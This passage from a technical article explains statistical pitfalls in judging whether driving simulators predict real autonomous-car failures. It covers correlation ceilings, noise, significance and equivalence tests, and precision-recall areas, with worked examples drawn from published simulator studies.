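When each scene has only a pass or a fail on each platform, r can reach 1 only if both platforms have the same failure rate. Let p be the share of scenes that fail in simulation, q the share that fail in reality, and s the share that fail in both. The formula for r then becomes

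r = (s − pq) / √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)].

Suppose the car fails more often in simulation, so that p is larger than q. The shared failures can't outnumber the real ones, so s is at most q. Putting s = q into the formula and simplifying gives the highest possible value,

r_max = √[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))].

If 10% of scenes fail in simulation and 1% fail in reality, the highest possible correlation is √(0.009/0.099), or about 0.30. The table keeps the real failure rate at 1% and varies the simulated rate.

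| Scenes that fail in simulation | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible r | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The simulator that reported a tenth of every true probability could still have an r of 1 because it could give a scene a low probability instead of zero. When each scene is only marked as a pass or a failure, platforms with different failure rates must have different results on some scenes, and each difference lowers r.

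In a set of 1,000 scenes, the 10% and 1% rates mean 100 simulated failures and 10 real ones. The correlation is highest when all ten real failures are among the 100 simulated ones. Such a simulator would be very useful, because a team could skip the other 900 scenes at the track and still find every failure, yet r is only 0.30. If the rates are swapped, 100 scenes fail in reality and the simulator finds ten of them with no false alarms. It misses 90% of the failures, but r is still 0.30. Interpreting an r from pass/fail data therefore requires the four counts behind it.

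Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, discuss dividing r by its ceiling, but note that others have urged caution when the two rates are far apart. The simulator with 90 false alarms shows why, because it would score a perfect 1. Olivier and Bell prefer the *odds ratio*, which here is shared failures times shared passes, divided by false alarms times missed failures. Unequal failure rates put no ceiling on it. But it is infinite whenever there are no missed failures, however many false alarms there are, so it doesn't measure agreement either.

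### How noise lowers r

Random variation in the estimated failure probabilities pulls r towards zero, even if the simulator is perfect. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904, and Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, give a modern account. For each platform, define the *reliability* R as the share of the variation between scenes that is real:

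R = variance of the underlying probabilities / (variance of the underlying probabilities + variance of the noise).

If the noise on one platform is independent of the noise on the other, then on average

observed r ≈ underlying r × √(R_sim × R_ref),

where R_sim is the reliability in simulation and R_ref the reliability on the reference platform.

Suppose the true failure probabilities have a mean and standard deviation of 0.05, and the simulator has exactly the right failure probability in every scene. The variance of the underlying probabilities is 0.05², or 0.0025. The noise in a scene with failure probability p and N runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. The average of p(1 − p) across scenes is the mean of p minus the mean of p², or 0.05 − (0.05² + 0.0025) = 0.045. With five runs per scene, the noise variance is 0.045/5, or 0.009, more than three times the real variance. The reliability on each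 platform is therefore 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.009), or about 0.22. Since the underlying r is 1, the observed r would also be about 0.22.

| Runs per scene on each platform | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed r for a perfect simulator | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

A perfect simulator would count as weakly correlated with reality at five runs per scene, by the labels that Fei and colleagues use. A low r is therefore little evidence against a simulator when a study has rare failures and few runs per scene.

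Adding simulated runs raises r only up to a point. With five runs per scene on the reference platform and an unlimited number in simulation, R_sim is 1 and the perfect simulator's r rises to √0.22, about 0.47. The robot-arm study used 20 simulated runs and 5 physical ones for each combination of control model, task and disturbance. With those numbers of runs for each driving scene and the probabilities above, a perfect simulator would have an r of about 0.34. Bland and Altman similarly note that even a perfect new method of medical measurement won't agree with an old one that gives variable readings.

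Adding scenes makes r vary less between experiments but doesn't remove this bias. Saccenti and colleagues point out that certain measurement errors don't cancel out as the sample grows. With 10,000 scenes and five runs each, r would be very close to 0.22, which is still biased. Running each scene more times brings r closer to its underlying value.

Errors shared by the two platforms can raise r instead. In the digital siblings study, a cell that happens to contain unusually hard roads tends to look dangerous on every platform. The resulting r describes those roads fairly well, but it may be too high for the classes of roads that the cells represent.

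Researchers can try to correct for noise by dividing the observed r by √(R_sim × R_ref). They can estimate each platform's reliability by repeating the runs on it and correlating the two sets of results. These estimates are noisy when reliability is low. If the observed r is 0.22 and both reliabilities are estimated at 0.15 when they are really 0.22, the corrected r is about 1.5, which is impossible for a correlation. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, a psychology paper, simulated realistic experiments with a true correlation of 0.80 and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. Adding runs on the noisier platform is safer, if the budget allows it.

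### How the choice of scenes changes r

The value of r also depends on how widely the scenes differ in difficulty. Readings from Bland and Altman's two breathing meters had an r of 0.94 across everyone they measured, but 0.88 for people with readings below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 for the rest. The value was lower in each group because the readings covered a narrower range, even though the meters were no worse.

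The effect can be much larger. Suppose a simulator's estimate of the failure probability is always off by five percentage points, too high as often as too low. If half the scenes have a true failure probability of 5% and half have 15%, r is 0.71. Replacing the 15% scenes with scenes that have a 65% failure probability raises r to 0.99, even though the simulator's errors are the same size.

Noise also lowers r less when failure rates vary more across scenes. With five runs per scene on each platform, a perfect simulator would have an r of about 0.13 on scenes with failure rates of 5% or 15%, and about 0.77 on scenes with rates of 5% or 65%.

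Searching for failures tends to widen the range in this way. The failure probabilities of random roads cluster near zero. DeepHyperion keeps the worst-driven road in each cell, which raises the failure probability in cells where a failure is possible and leaves it at zero in cells where the car handles every road. The resulting r is computed over a mixture of very easy and very hard scenes, and would probably be lower for the same simulator on a random sample of roads.

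A search can also lower r. Roads that it keeps because of a chance failure in one simulator will often pass on another platform. If a team tests on the track only those scenes with a simulated failure probability of 1, the simulated values do not vary and r cannot be calculated.

For the combined prediction from two simulators, Biagiola and colleagues found r between 0.57 and 0.71 for the three driving models trained on plain images, and between 0.42 and 0.46 for the three trained on restyled ones. This difference may partly be an effect of range. The models trained on restyled images drove better in the digital twin, and better drivers have fewer failures, which leaves less variation to correlate and increases the influence of noise. But restyling the images could also have changed how well the simulators match the twin. The study doesn't separate these explanations, so the lower values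 don't show that simulation predicts failures less well for models trained on restyled images.

For the same reason, we can't tell which simulator is better by comparing values of r from studies that used different scenes. Running both simulators on the same scenes avoids the problem. Researchers can also report the calibration slope. It is less sensitive to range when they choose scenes by simulated probability, because choosing more extreme probabilities doesn't by itself change the slope of a straight-line fit.

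### When rank correlation helps

*Spearman's rank correlation* replaces each probability with its position in the order from safest to most dangerous and calculates r on those positions. It suits a team that only wants to know which scenes to test first. A simulator that gets the order right scores 1 even if the relationship between its probabilities and the real ones is a curve instead of a straight line. One extreme scene also affects rank correlation much less. In the earlier example with 99 unrelated scenes and one in which the car always fails, Pearson correlation is 0.96 and rank correlation is about 0.03.

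Rank correlation is much less helpful when most scenes have an estimated failure probability of zero. These scenes are tied, and the usual method gives each of them the average of their ranks. With pass/fail data there are only two groups of tied scenes, so rank correlation equals Pearson correlation and has the same ceiling. Repeating each scene a few times breaks few of the ties. In the example with a mean failure probability of 0.05 and five runs per scene, more than three quarters of the scenes would tie at zero on each platform.

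Some versions of rank correlation have a lower maximum when there are many ties. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses one based on how often pairs of observations fall in the same order on both variables and how often they fall in opposite orders, with ties counting as neither. If ties occur only at zero, its maximum is 1 − z³, where z is the larger of the two shares of zeros. With 80% zeros on both platforms, a perfect simulator would score 0.49. The paper applies the method to 40,284 insurance customers in Spain, of whom 94% had made no motor claim and 91% no home claim, so the highest possible value was about 0.17. Under the usual average-position method, the maximum for those customers would be about 0.80 if the data recorded only whether each had claimed. A rank correlation from data full of zeros is therefore hard to interpret without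 knowing how ties were handled.

If 80 out of 100 scenes show no failures in simulation, no formula can rank those 80 by danger from their failure counts. A finer measure, such as how close the car came to leaving its lane, would put most of them in order. Biagiola and colleagues tried such a measure when they correlated the car's greatest distance from the lane centre in simulation with its failure probability in the digital twin. For the combined simulators, r was higher than with simulated failure probabilities for two of the six driving models and lower for the other four. These are Pearson correlations, so they don't show whether the distances ranked the scenes better.

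## What a significance test on the correlation shows

Studies often report a p-value with each correlation, r. The p-value is the probability of getting an r at least as far from zero as the observed one if a *null hypothesis* were true. The usual null hypothesis is that the simulated and true failure probabilities have no linear relation, so r would be zero across all scenes of the kind the study sampled. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

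A low p-value is evidence only that the simulator is better than no information about which scenes are dangerous. Sharp bends will probably be harder than gentle ones both in the real world and in any simulator that copies the shape of the road. A formula that used only the curvature of the sharpest bend might well correlate significantly with real failures too. A team deciding whether to pay for a simulator would want to know how much it improves on such a formula. Biagiola and colleagues compare their pair of simulators with each simulator alone, which is a harder test than a comparison with zero correlation, but they don't compare the pair with a simple formula.

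### The usual formula and its assumptions

With n scenes, the standard test converts r into

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compares the result with the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which is close to a bell curve when n is large. In the earlier example with 100 scenes, five failures on each platform and two shared, r is 0.37. This makes t about 3.9 and p about 0.0002.

Since t grows with the number of scenes, a weak correlation becomes significant in a large enough study. The table gives the smallest r with a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

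| Scenes | 20 | 80 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest significant r | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With 10,000 scenes, a simulator could pass the test and be almost useless for choosing which scenes to try on a track.

The formula assumes that the scenes are independent. It also assumes that the true failure probabilities follow a bell curve around a straight line, with the same spread at every simulated probability. Failure probabilities rarely fit this pattern, because most are zero and none can be negative. *The robusTest package* (2022), a paper on statistical software, warns that outside the standard linear model the usual Pearson test is not well calibrated, meaning that its false-positive rate can differ from the intended 5%.

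### Exact and permutation tests

When each scene has only a pass or a fail on each platform, nobody needs the bell curve. If the two platforms' results were unrelated, the five real failures could be any five of the 100 scenes, and there are 75,287,520 ways to choose them. The number of ways that include exactly two of the five simulated failures is

(ways to choose 2 of 5) × (ways to choose 3 of 95) = 10 × 138,415 = 1,384,150.

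Exactly two shared failures would occur by chance with a probability of 1.84%. Fisher's exact test adds the probabilities of three, four and five shared failures, which gives a p-value of 0.019, more than a hundred times the formula's 0.0002.

| Shared failures | r | p from the t formula | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.0002 | 0.019 |
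| 3 | 0.58 | less than 0.000000001 | 0.0006 |

The two methods disagree because r can take only six values here, and its distribution under chance is strongly skewed to the right. If failures on the two platforms were unrelated, the platforms would share no failures 77% of the time and one failure 21% of the time, so r would nearly always be −0.05 or 0.16. The t formula instead assumes a smooth, symmetric distribution, which gives almost no probability to values as high as 0.37.

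Both p-values are below 0.05, so the correlation is significant by either test. Yet the simulator misses three of the five real failures, and three of the five failures it predicts are false alarms. The significance also depends on a single shared failure, since with one instead of two the exact p-value would be 0.23.

A *permutation test* extends the same idea to graded failure probabilities. The researcher keeps the simulated probabilities in place, shuffles the true ones among the scenes and recalculates r. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of r values at least as far from zero as the original, counting the original as one of the shuffles. The test works however many of the probabilities are zero, because the shuffled data contain the same values as the real data.

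Shuffling tests whether the two sets of probabilities are independent, which is stricter than having no linear relation. The two conditions are the same for pass/fail results and, as *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) notes, for quantities that follow a joint bell curve. They can differ for graded probabilities.

Suppose that 90% of scenes have a failure probability of exactly 10% on both platforms. In the other scenes, the probability is either 0% or 20%, decided by a separate fair coin toss for each platform. The underlying r is zero, because whether one of these scenes has a probability of 0% or 20% in simulation, it is equally likely to have either value on the other platform. But the platforms are not independent, because any scene that differs from 10% on one platform also differs from 10% on the other.

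*Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of tests based on shuffling, gives the formula needed to see what happens next. In a large sample with an underlying r of zero, √n × r has a variance of

τ² = E[(x − μₓ)²(y − μᵧ)²] / (σₓ²σᵧ²),

where E means the average over scenes, μₓ and μᵧ are the mean failure probabilities, and σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances. Shuffling always produces a variance of about 1, because it breaks up the pairs in which both platforms are far from average. In the example, τ² is 10. The real r therefore varies about three times as much as the shuffled ones, and a permutation test at the 5% level would find a "significant" correlation about 54% of the time. Half of those correlations would be negative.

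DiCiccio and Romano's remedy, according to the review, is to estimate τ from the data and divide √n × r by it, for the original data and for every shuffle. This keeps the test exact if the platforms are independent, and makes it approximately right in large samples if they are only uncorrelated. A study with only a handful of failing scenes does not count as a large sample here, because the estimate of τ depends almost entirely on those scenes.

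### Confidence intervals for r

A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value, because it shows which underlying correlations are compatible with the data. The usual method is Fisher's transformation,

Z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that Z varies by roughly the same amount whatever the underlying correlation. The 95% interval for Z is Z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and reversing the transformation turns its two ends back into correlations.

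For the driving model Dave-2, trained on plain images, Biagiola and colleagues report a correlation of r = 0.710 between the pair of simulators and the digital twin, and r = 0.650 for BeamNG, the better single simulator. Calculating a confidence interval also requires the number of cells in the grid. The reported p-values, most of them rounded to a power of ten, imply roughly 75 to 100 cells depending on the driving model, and about 80 for Dave-2. Readers can check this inferred count against the study's shared code and results in testingautomated-usi's *Replication Package for the paper* (2023), which includes a script for recalculating the correlations.

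With 80 cells, the interval for the correlation is about 0.58 to 0.80 for the pair and 0.50 to 0.76 for BeamNG. Both intervals are far from zero, so these simulators clearly give some information about where the car fails in the twin. But the intervals are wide enough that the underlying correlation could be moderate or high.

Fisher's interval relies on the same bell-curve assumption as the t test. In the 100-scene example it runs from 0.19 to 0.53, which is much too narrow. The *bootstrap* is an alternative. The researcher draws 100 scenes at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, calculates r, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the r values form the interval. Each scene's simulated and true values must stay together, as must all repeated runs of a scene, as in the traffic comparison by Li and colleagues.

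About 13% of the resamples would contain neither of the two scenes with a shared failure (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times is 0.13), and in those r is at or just below zero. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from slightly below zero to about 0.75, even though the exact p-value is 0.019. The exact test is the better guide to whether there is any relation, because it involves no approximation, while the bootstrap has only two shared failures to resample. Still, the width of the interval shows that those 100 scenes give only a rough estimate of r.

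### Comparing two simulators

The p-value was about 10⁻¹³ for the pair of simulators and about 10⁻¹¹ for BeamNG. Each test compared one correlation with zero, so the p-values don't show whether the pair's correlation of 0.710 is reliably higher than BeamNG's 0.650.

Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, describe a common form of this mistake, in which researchers find one significant and one non-significant correlation and conclude that the two differ. With 80 scenes, an r of 0.23 has a p-value of 0.04 and an r of 0.21 has a p-value of 0.06. One simulator's correlation would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold and the other's would not, although a difference of 0.02 between them is trivial.

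Overlapping confidence intervals don't settle whether the two correlations differ, because both use the same scenes and reference results. An odd result from the digital twin in one cell would tend to raise or lower both correlations together, so much of the error would cancel in the difference between them. A test of that difference has to account for this, which requires a third correlation, between the two simulators' predictions.

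*Steiger's test* applies Fisher's transformation to both correlations and calculates

z = (Z₁ − Z₂)√(n − 3) / √(2 − 2c),

where c estimates how strongly the errors in Z₁ and Z₂ are correlated. *Calculation for the test of the difference between two dependent correlations* (2013) is an online calculator for it. When the two simulators' predictions are very similar, c is close to 1, the denominator is small, and even a small difference can be significant. *Williams' test* uses the same three correlations in a t statistic, and usually gives a similar answer. In a made-up example by Diedenhofen and Musch with 291 people, correlations of 0.10 and 0.32 differ with a p-value of 0.0059 under both tests.

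Biagiola and colleagues do not report the correlation between BeamNG's predictions and those of the pair. It is probably high, because the pair's prediction is BeamNG's failure probability multiplied by Udacity's. The table shows how much the answer depends on this correlation, assuming 80 cells.

| Correlation between the two predictions | p for 0.710 against 0.650 |
|---|---|
| Ignored, as if the scenes were different | 0.49 |
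| 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 |

The published figures therefore don't show whether adding Udacity helped for this driving model. A confidence interval for the difference would show how much it might have helped. *Package {cocor}* (Diedenhofen, 2022) documents a method by Zou that combines the two Fisher intervals and allows for their shared scenes. If the two predictions have a correlation of 0.90, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.15, so adding Udacity could have made no difference or a useful one.

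These tests all assume normally distributed data, so a *paired bootstrap* is safer for failure probabilities. The researcher resamples scenes as before, but keeps each scene's three values together, one from each simulator and one from the reference platform. Each resample gives two correlations, and the middle 95% of the differences between them forms the confidence interval. The same procedure would compare a simulator with the curvature formula, which most teams could implement in an afternoon.

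### Neighbouring scenes

Eighty cells may contain less information than 80 independent scenes. A car that struggles on roads with three turns and a maximum curvature of 0.24 will probably struggle on roads in the neighboring cell, which have three turns and a maximum curvature of 0.25. The search also makes new roads by altering old ones, so roads in different cells can share most of their shape.

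When failure probabilities change smoothly across the grid on both platforms, two unrelated maps can match by accident. Each might have a single dangerous region covering ten cells. If those regions overlap, the ten cells look like ten separate agreements, although there was only one coincidence. Shuffling individual cells doesn't reproduce this kind of overlap, because it scatters each region across the grid. The shuffled correlations are therefore too small, and the p-value is too low. *Randomization Inference* describes the same problem for measurements taken over time, where shuffling removes the dependence between neighbouring moments.

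If the 80 cells carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the confidence interval for r = 0.710 would widen from 0.58–0.80 to about 0.39–0.88, and the p-value would still be below 0.001. Dependence between cells is therefore unlikely to account for the study's strongest correlations, but it could make the estimates much less precise. A weak correlation could more easily lose significance. For one driving model, Chauffeur trained on restyled images, the correlation between the car's distance from the lane centre in Udacity and its failure probability in the twin was 0.260, with p = 0.025, which implies about 74 cells. If those carried only as much information as 37 independent cells, p would be about 0.12.

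Researchers can allow for dependence between neighbouring cells by resampling blocks of cells instead of single cells. This works only with enough blocks, and a grid of 80 cells doesn't provide many. Testing on new roads generated independently, without a search, would give better evidence.

### Many comparisons

Biagiola and colleagues calculated 36 correlations with the digital twin. They tested three predictors (each simulator and the pair) for six driving models, once with failure probability and once with distance from the lane centre. If none of the correlations were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 84%.

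The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0014. At least 32 of the 36 correlations pass, so multiple testing is not a serious objection to the claim that these simulators carry some information. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. *Randomization Inference* recommends joint tests that account for the overlap and so detect more real effects. One version for several simulators shuffles the reference results, recalculates every simulator's correlation and records only the largest. Repeating this thousands of times shows how high the largest correlation would get by chance.

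If a team picks the best of several simulators after seeing the results, that simulator's observed correlation will be too high on average, and no significance threshold corrects this. Suppose ten simulators all have an underlying correlation of 0.5 with reality. Over 80 scenes, the highest of the ten observed correlations would be about 0.62 on average if their errors were independent. The bias would be smaller if all ten were tested on the same scenes, because their errors would tend to be correlated. A team can avoid the bias by picking the simulator on one set of scenes and reporting its correlation on another.

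The pair had a higher correlation than either single simulator for four of the six driving models, but this count calls for the same caution. If all three predictors were equally good and the six results were independent, the pair would have a 10% chance of coming first at least four times. The six models share simulators and training roads, so their results are weaker evidence than six independent trials.

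### Reading a high p-value as "the same"

The opposite mistake is to treat a p-value above 0.05 as proof that two things are equal. Biagiola and colleagues come close to this when they compare steering errors. Before letting the models drive, they gave each one about 26,000 recorded images from the three simulators, covering ten roads driven in both directions. For each image, they subtracted the conventional controller's steering angle from the model's predicted angle.

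They then sorted each simulator's errors into bins and calculated the share in each bin. They measured the difference between two simulators with the *Wasserstein distance*, the area between the two curves showing what share of errors falls below each value. They also ran a rank-based Wilcoxon test on the shares in the bins. Where p was above 0.05, they called the two distributions "statistically indistinguishable". The results for Dave-2 trained on plain images show the problem.

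| Compared with the digital twin | Distance | p |
|---|---|---|
| Udacity | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Both simulators combined | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| BeamNG | 0.047 | 0.101 |

Udacity's errors were the closest to the twin's, yet only Udacity's differed significantly from the twin's. BeamNG's were the furthest away and have the highest p-value. Treating a higher p-value as a sign of greater similarity would therefore rank the three in exactly the reverse order.

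This can happen because the test uses only the heights of the bins and ignores their order. If every error in one simulator fell in the lowest bin and every error in another fell in the highest, the first simulator would be higher by 1 in the lowest bin and lower by 1 in the highest. These differences would cancel, and the test would show no difference even though the simulators' errors were very different. The test's sample size is also the number of bins, which the researchers choose, rather than the number of images.

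The study addresses part of this objection with a power analysis, since a non-significant result might only mean that a study is too small. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size, and the study required at least 0.8. The tests of the combined simulators met that requirement for all six driving models, with p-values from 0.053 to 0.394. The test of BeamNG, with a p-value of 0.101, did not, so the study doesn't claim that BeamNG's errors match the twin's.

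A power analysis is a reasonable response to a small sample, but this one doesn't justify the conclusion, because the paper calculated power from the individual prediction errors, while the Wilcoxon test used the bins. High power in a test on thousands of errors is little evidence of high power in a test on far fewer bins. Power also depends on the size of the difference to be detected, which the paper's description of the analysis doesn't give. If researchers use the difference they observed, the power calculation adds no information, because in a standard test a p-value of 0.053 always corresponds to a power of about 50%.

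### Testing for equivalence

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no important difference. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the real difference is at least that large, and the researcher claims equivalence only after rejecting it. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. A small or noisy study has a wide interval, so it fails to show equivalence. An ordinary test is more likely to end with "no significant difference" when the study is small or noisy.

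In Li and colleagues' comparison of replayed and responsive traffic, the rise of 0.04 in the share of episodes with an at-fault collision was not significant. But the upper end of its 95% interval, 0.10, would mean about 66 extra collisions in 656 episodes. The matching 90% interval is roughly −0.01 to 0.09, so an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 would fail. These data don't show whether the type of traffic changes the at-fault rate.

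For steering errors, the Wasserstein distance can't be negative, so only its upper confidence limit matters. Researchers could estimate that limit by resampling whole roads, since consecutive images from one drive are nearly identical. They could then check whether it is below the margin, though with only ten roads it may not be. To set the margin, they could add steering errors of known size to the driving model's commands in the digital twin and find the size at which the car starts to leave its lane more often.

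A team could also test whether the underlying correlation exceeds a useful minimum, such as 0.5, instead of zero. With 80 cells, the pair's r of 0.710 passes easily and BeamNG's 0.650 just passes. This would be less helpful than an equivalence test on the difference between the simulated and real failure rates, because r ignores errors of scale and so can't show that the two rates are close.

Demonstrating that the platforms have equivalent failure rates takes many paired tests. Suppose their true failure rates are the same, they give different results in 10% of scenes, and the equivalence margin is five percentage points. A study would then need about 340 independent scenes for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Fremont and colleagues managed about 25 track runs in half a day. At that pace, the study would take around 14 half-days of driving, even with one run per scene and no setup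 time.

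## Precision-recall curves for predicting which scenes fail

A team with time for ten track tests wants to know which ten scenes to choose. Correlation is a roundabout guide to that. A *precision-recall curve* is more direct, because it treats the simulator as a predictor that picks out scenes and counts how many of its picks are right. *Precision* is the share of predicted failures that also happen on the reference platform, and *recall* is the share of the reference platform's failures that the simulator predicted:

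precision = shared failures / (shared failures + false alarms)

recall = shared failures / (shared failures + missed failures)

Shared passes appear in neither formula, so adding uneventful scenes, which raises r a little, won't raise precision or recall.

### Building the curve

The researcher labels each scene as failing or passing on the reference platform, then predicts failure for every scene whose simulated failure probability is at or above a threshold. Each threshold gives one value of precision and one of recall. Lowering the threshold adds predicted failures, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision can rise or fall.

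Suppose three of ten scenes fail on the reference platform. The failing scenes have simulated probabilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and the seven passing scenes have 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and four zeros.

| Threshold | Scenes predicted to fail | Shared failures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
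| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The curve plots precision against recall. A perfect simulator would keep a precision of 1 until it had found every failing scene. The curve depends only on how the simulated probabilities rank the scenes, not on how large the probabilities are.

### From the curve to an area

The area under the curve, or AUC-PRC, condenses all these thresholds into one number between 0 and 1. The most common way to calculate it is *average precision*. The documentation for scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives the formula as

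AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ,

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth threshold. Each increase in recall is multiplied by the precision at the point where it happens. In the example, recall rises by a third at thresholds of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, so the average precision is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.30)/3, or about 0.66.

Joining the points with straight lines makes little difference here, giving an area of 0.64, but it can badly overstate the area in other cases. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) explains why. Suppose that lowering a threshold takes a predictor from 5 correct predictions and 5 false alarms to 10 correct predictions and 30 false alarms. Precision falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Each extra correct prediction adds five false alarms on average, so at the sixth correct prediction there are 10 false alarms and precision is 0.375, while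 a straight line would put it at 0.45. Precision falls quickly at first and then levels off, so the straight line is too high everywhere between the two points.

The error from joining points with a straight line is largest when the two points are far apart. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positives among more than 56,000 items, where a predictor finds 2% of the positives without a false alarm but can't separate the remaining positives from the negatives. The correct area under the precision-recall curve is 0.031, but a straight line gives 0.50.

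A simulator in which the car rarely fails produces a curve of this shape. Suppose 10 of 100 scenes fail on the reference platform, and the simulator assigns a failure probability of 1 to one of those ten and 0 to every other scene. Average precision is 0.19 and Davis and Goadrich's method gives 0.22, while joining the points with a straight line gives about 0.60. On its own, the 0.60 would mislead a reader into thinking the simulator predicts failures well, when it missed nine of the ten.

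### Tied scenes

In the ten-scene example, five scenes are tied at zero, and one of them fails on the reference platform. The average precision of 0.66 comes from adding all five in a single step. Ranking the failing scene ahead of the other four would raise the precision at that scene from 0.30 to 3/6 and the average precision to 0.72. Averaging over every possible order of the tied scenes gives 0.68. When this many scenes are tied at zero, a paper should say how it handled the ties.

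Software packages handle ties differently, and many users don't know which method theirs uses. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao et al., 2024) ran ten popular tools on the same predictions for 836,148 blood cells and got six different values for the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. The predictor gave each cell only a yes or a no, so nearly all the cells were tied. A study with one simulated run per scene has the same kind of data. One of the tools breaks ties by the order of the rows in the input file, so sorting the file differently could change the result.

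The choice of tool can also change which predictor looks best. In a contest to predict a pregnancy complication, one of the 13 teams ranked first by some calculations and last by others. Chen and colleagues recommend naming the tool, its version and its method, and avoiding straight-line interpolation. Biagiola and colleagues say only that they computed the area under the curve "at increasing thresholds", which could describe any of these methods.

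### The chance level

A simulator that gave every scene the same probability of failure would have only one threshold, at which it predicted that every scene would fail. Its precision would equal the *prevalence*, the share of scenes that fail on the reference platform, so the prevalence is the chance level for the area under the curve. In the ten-scene example, the chance level is 0.30, so an area of 0.30 is no better than chance. If 2% of scenes failed, the chance level would be 0.02, and the same area would be far above it.

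Prevalence is only approximately right for a simulator that ranks scenes at random without ties. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, shows that such a ranking does better than prevalence on average, because the formula takes precision only at failing scenes, and each failing scene counts towards its own precision. A formula from Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, simplifies for a full ranking of N scenes with m failures to

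expected AP = (m − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − m)/(N − 1) × H/N,

where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. For three failures in ten scenes this is 0.45, well above 0.30. For 12 failures in 80 scenes it is 0.19 instead of 0.15. Bestgen found that the gap was below 0.01 in every case tested with at least 600 items.

The average precision of 0.66 is less impressive against this baseline. Three failures among ten scenes can occur in 120 combinations. If the simulated probabilities stay fixed and the ties at zero count as one step, 16 of those combinations give an average precision of at least 0.66, so the p-value is 0.13. *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* derives the expected area under the curve and its variance for random selection, so larger studies don't need to simulate thousands of shuffles.

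Since the chance level moves with prevalence, areas from test sets with different prevalence aren't directly comparable. Write π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the *false-alarm rate*, the share of passing scenes that the simulator predicts will fail. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) treats precision as a function of these three:

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

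If a simulator catches 80% of failing scenes and raises a false alarm on 10% of passing ones, its precision is 77% when 30% of scenes fail but 30% when only 5% do, even though it distinguishes failing from passing scenes equally well in both cases. Its precision would be lower still on ordinary roads, where failures are rarer. For the same reason, the area under a simulator's precision-recall curve will tend to be larger for a driving model that fails often than for one that rarely fails.

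One remedy is to rescale precision so that chance is always 0 and perfection is always 1. The software package *meval* (2025) implements a version that Flach and colleagues proposed, called *precision gain*:

precision gain = (precision − π) / [(1 − π) × precision].

For the simulator above, the rescaled precision is 0.875 at both prevalences, because substituting the formula for precision cancels the prevalence and leaves 1 − F/R. Flach's method also rescales recall, and the rescaled recall still depends on prevalence, so the area under the rescaled curve partly depends on it too. Testing both simulators on the same scenes with the same driving model is simpler.

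### What counts as a failing scene

A precision-recall curve requires a yes-or-no label for each scene, even when the reference platform gives a failure probability. Biagiola and colleagues label a cell as a failure if the car fails on any of its roads, so a cell where it fails on one road in ten gets the same label as a cell where it fails on all ten.

More runs also make a scene more likely to be labeled as failing. A scene with a true failure probability of 0.05 has a 5% chance of getting that label after one run, 64% after 20 runs and over 99% after 100. With enough runs, almost every scene gets the same label, even though more testing normally improves a measurement.

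In this example, ten of 100 scenes have a true failure probability of 50%, and the other ninety have one of 2%. A perfect simulator gives each scene its true probability. The table uses the expected number of scenes with each label.

| Runs per scene on the reference platform | Scenes labelled as failing | Chance level | Area for the perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
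| 20 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The area is highest in the last row, but there it is almost equal to what chance would give. Most of the scenes labelled as failing in that row are ones the car gets through 98% of the time, so the labels no longer separate the two groups perfectly, although the simulator still does.

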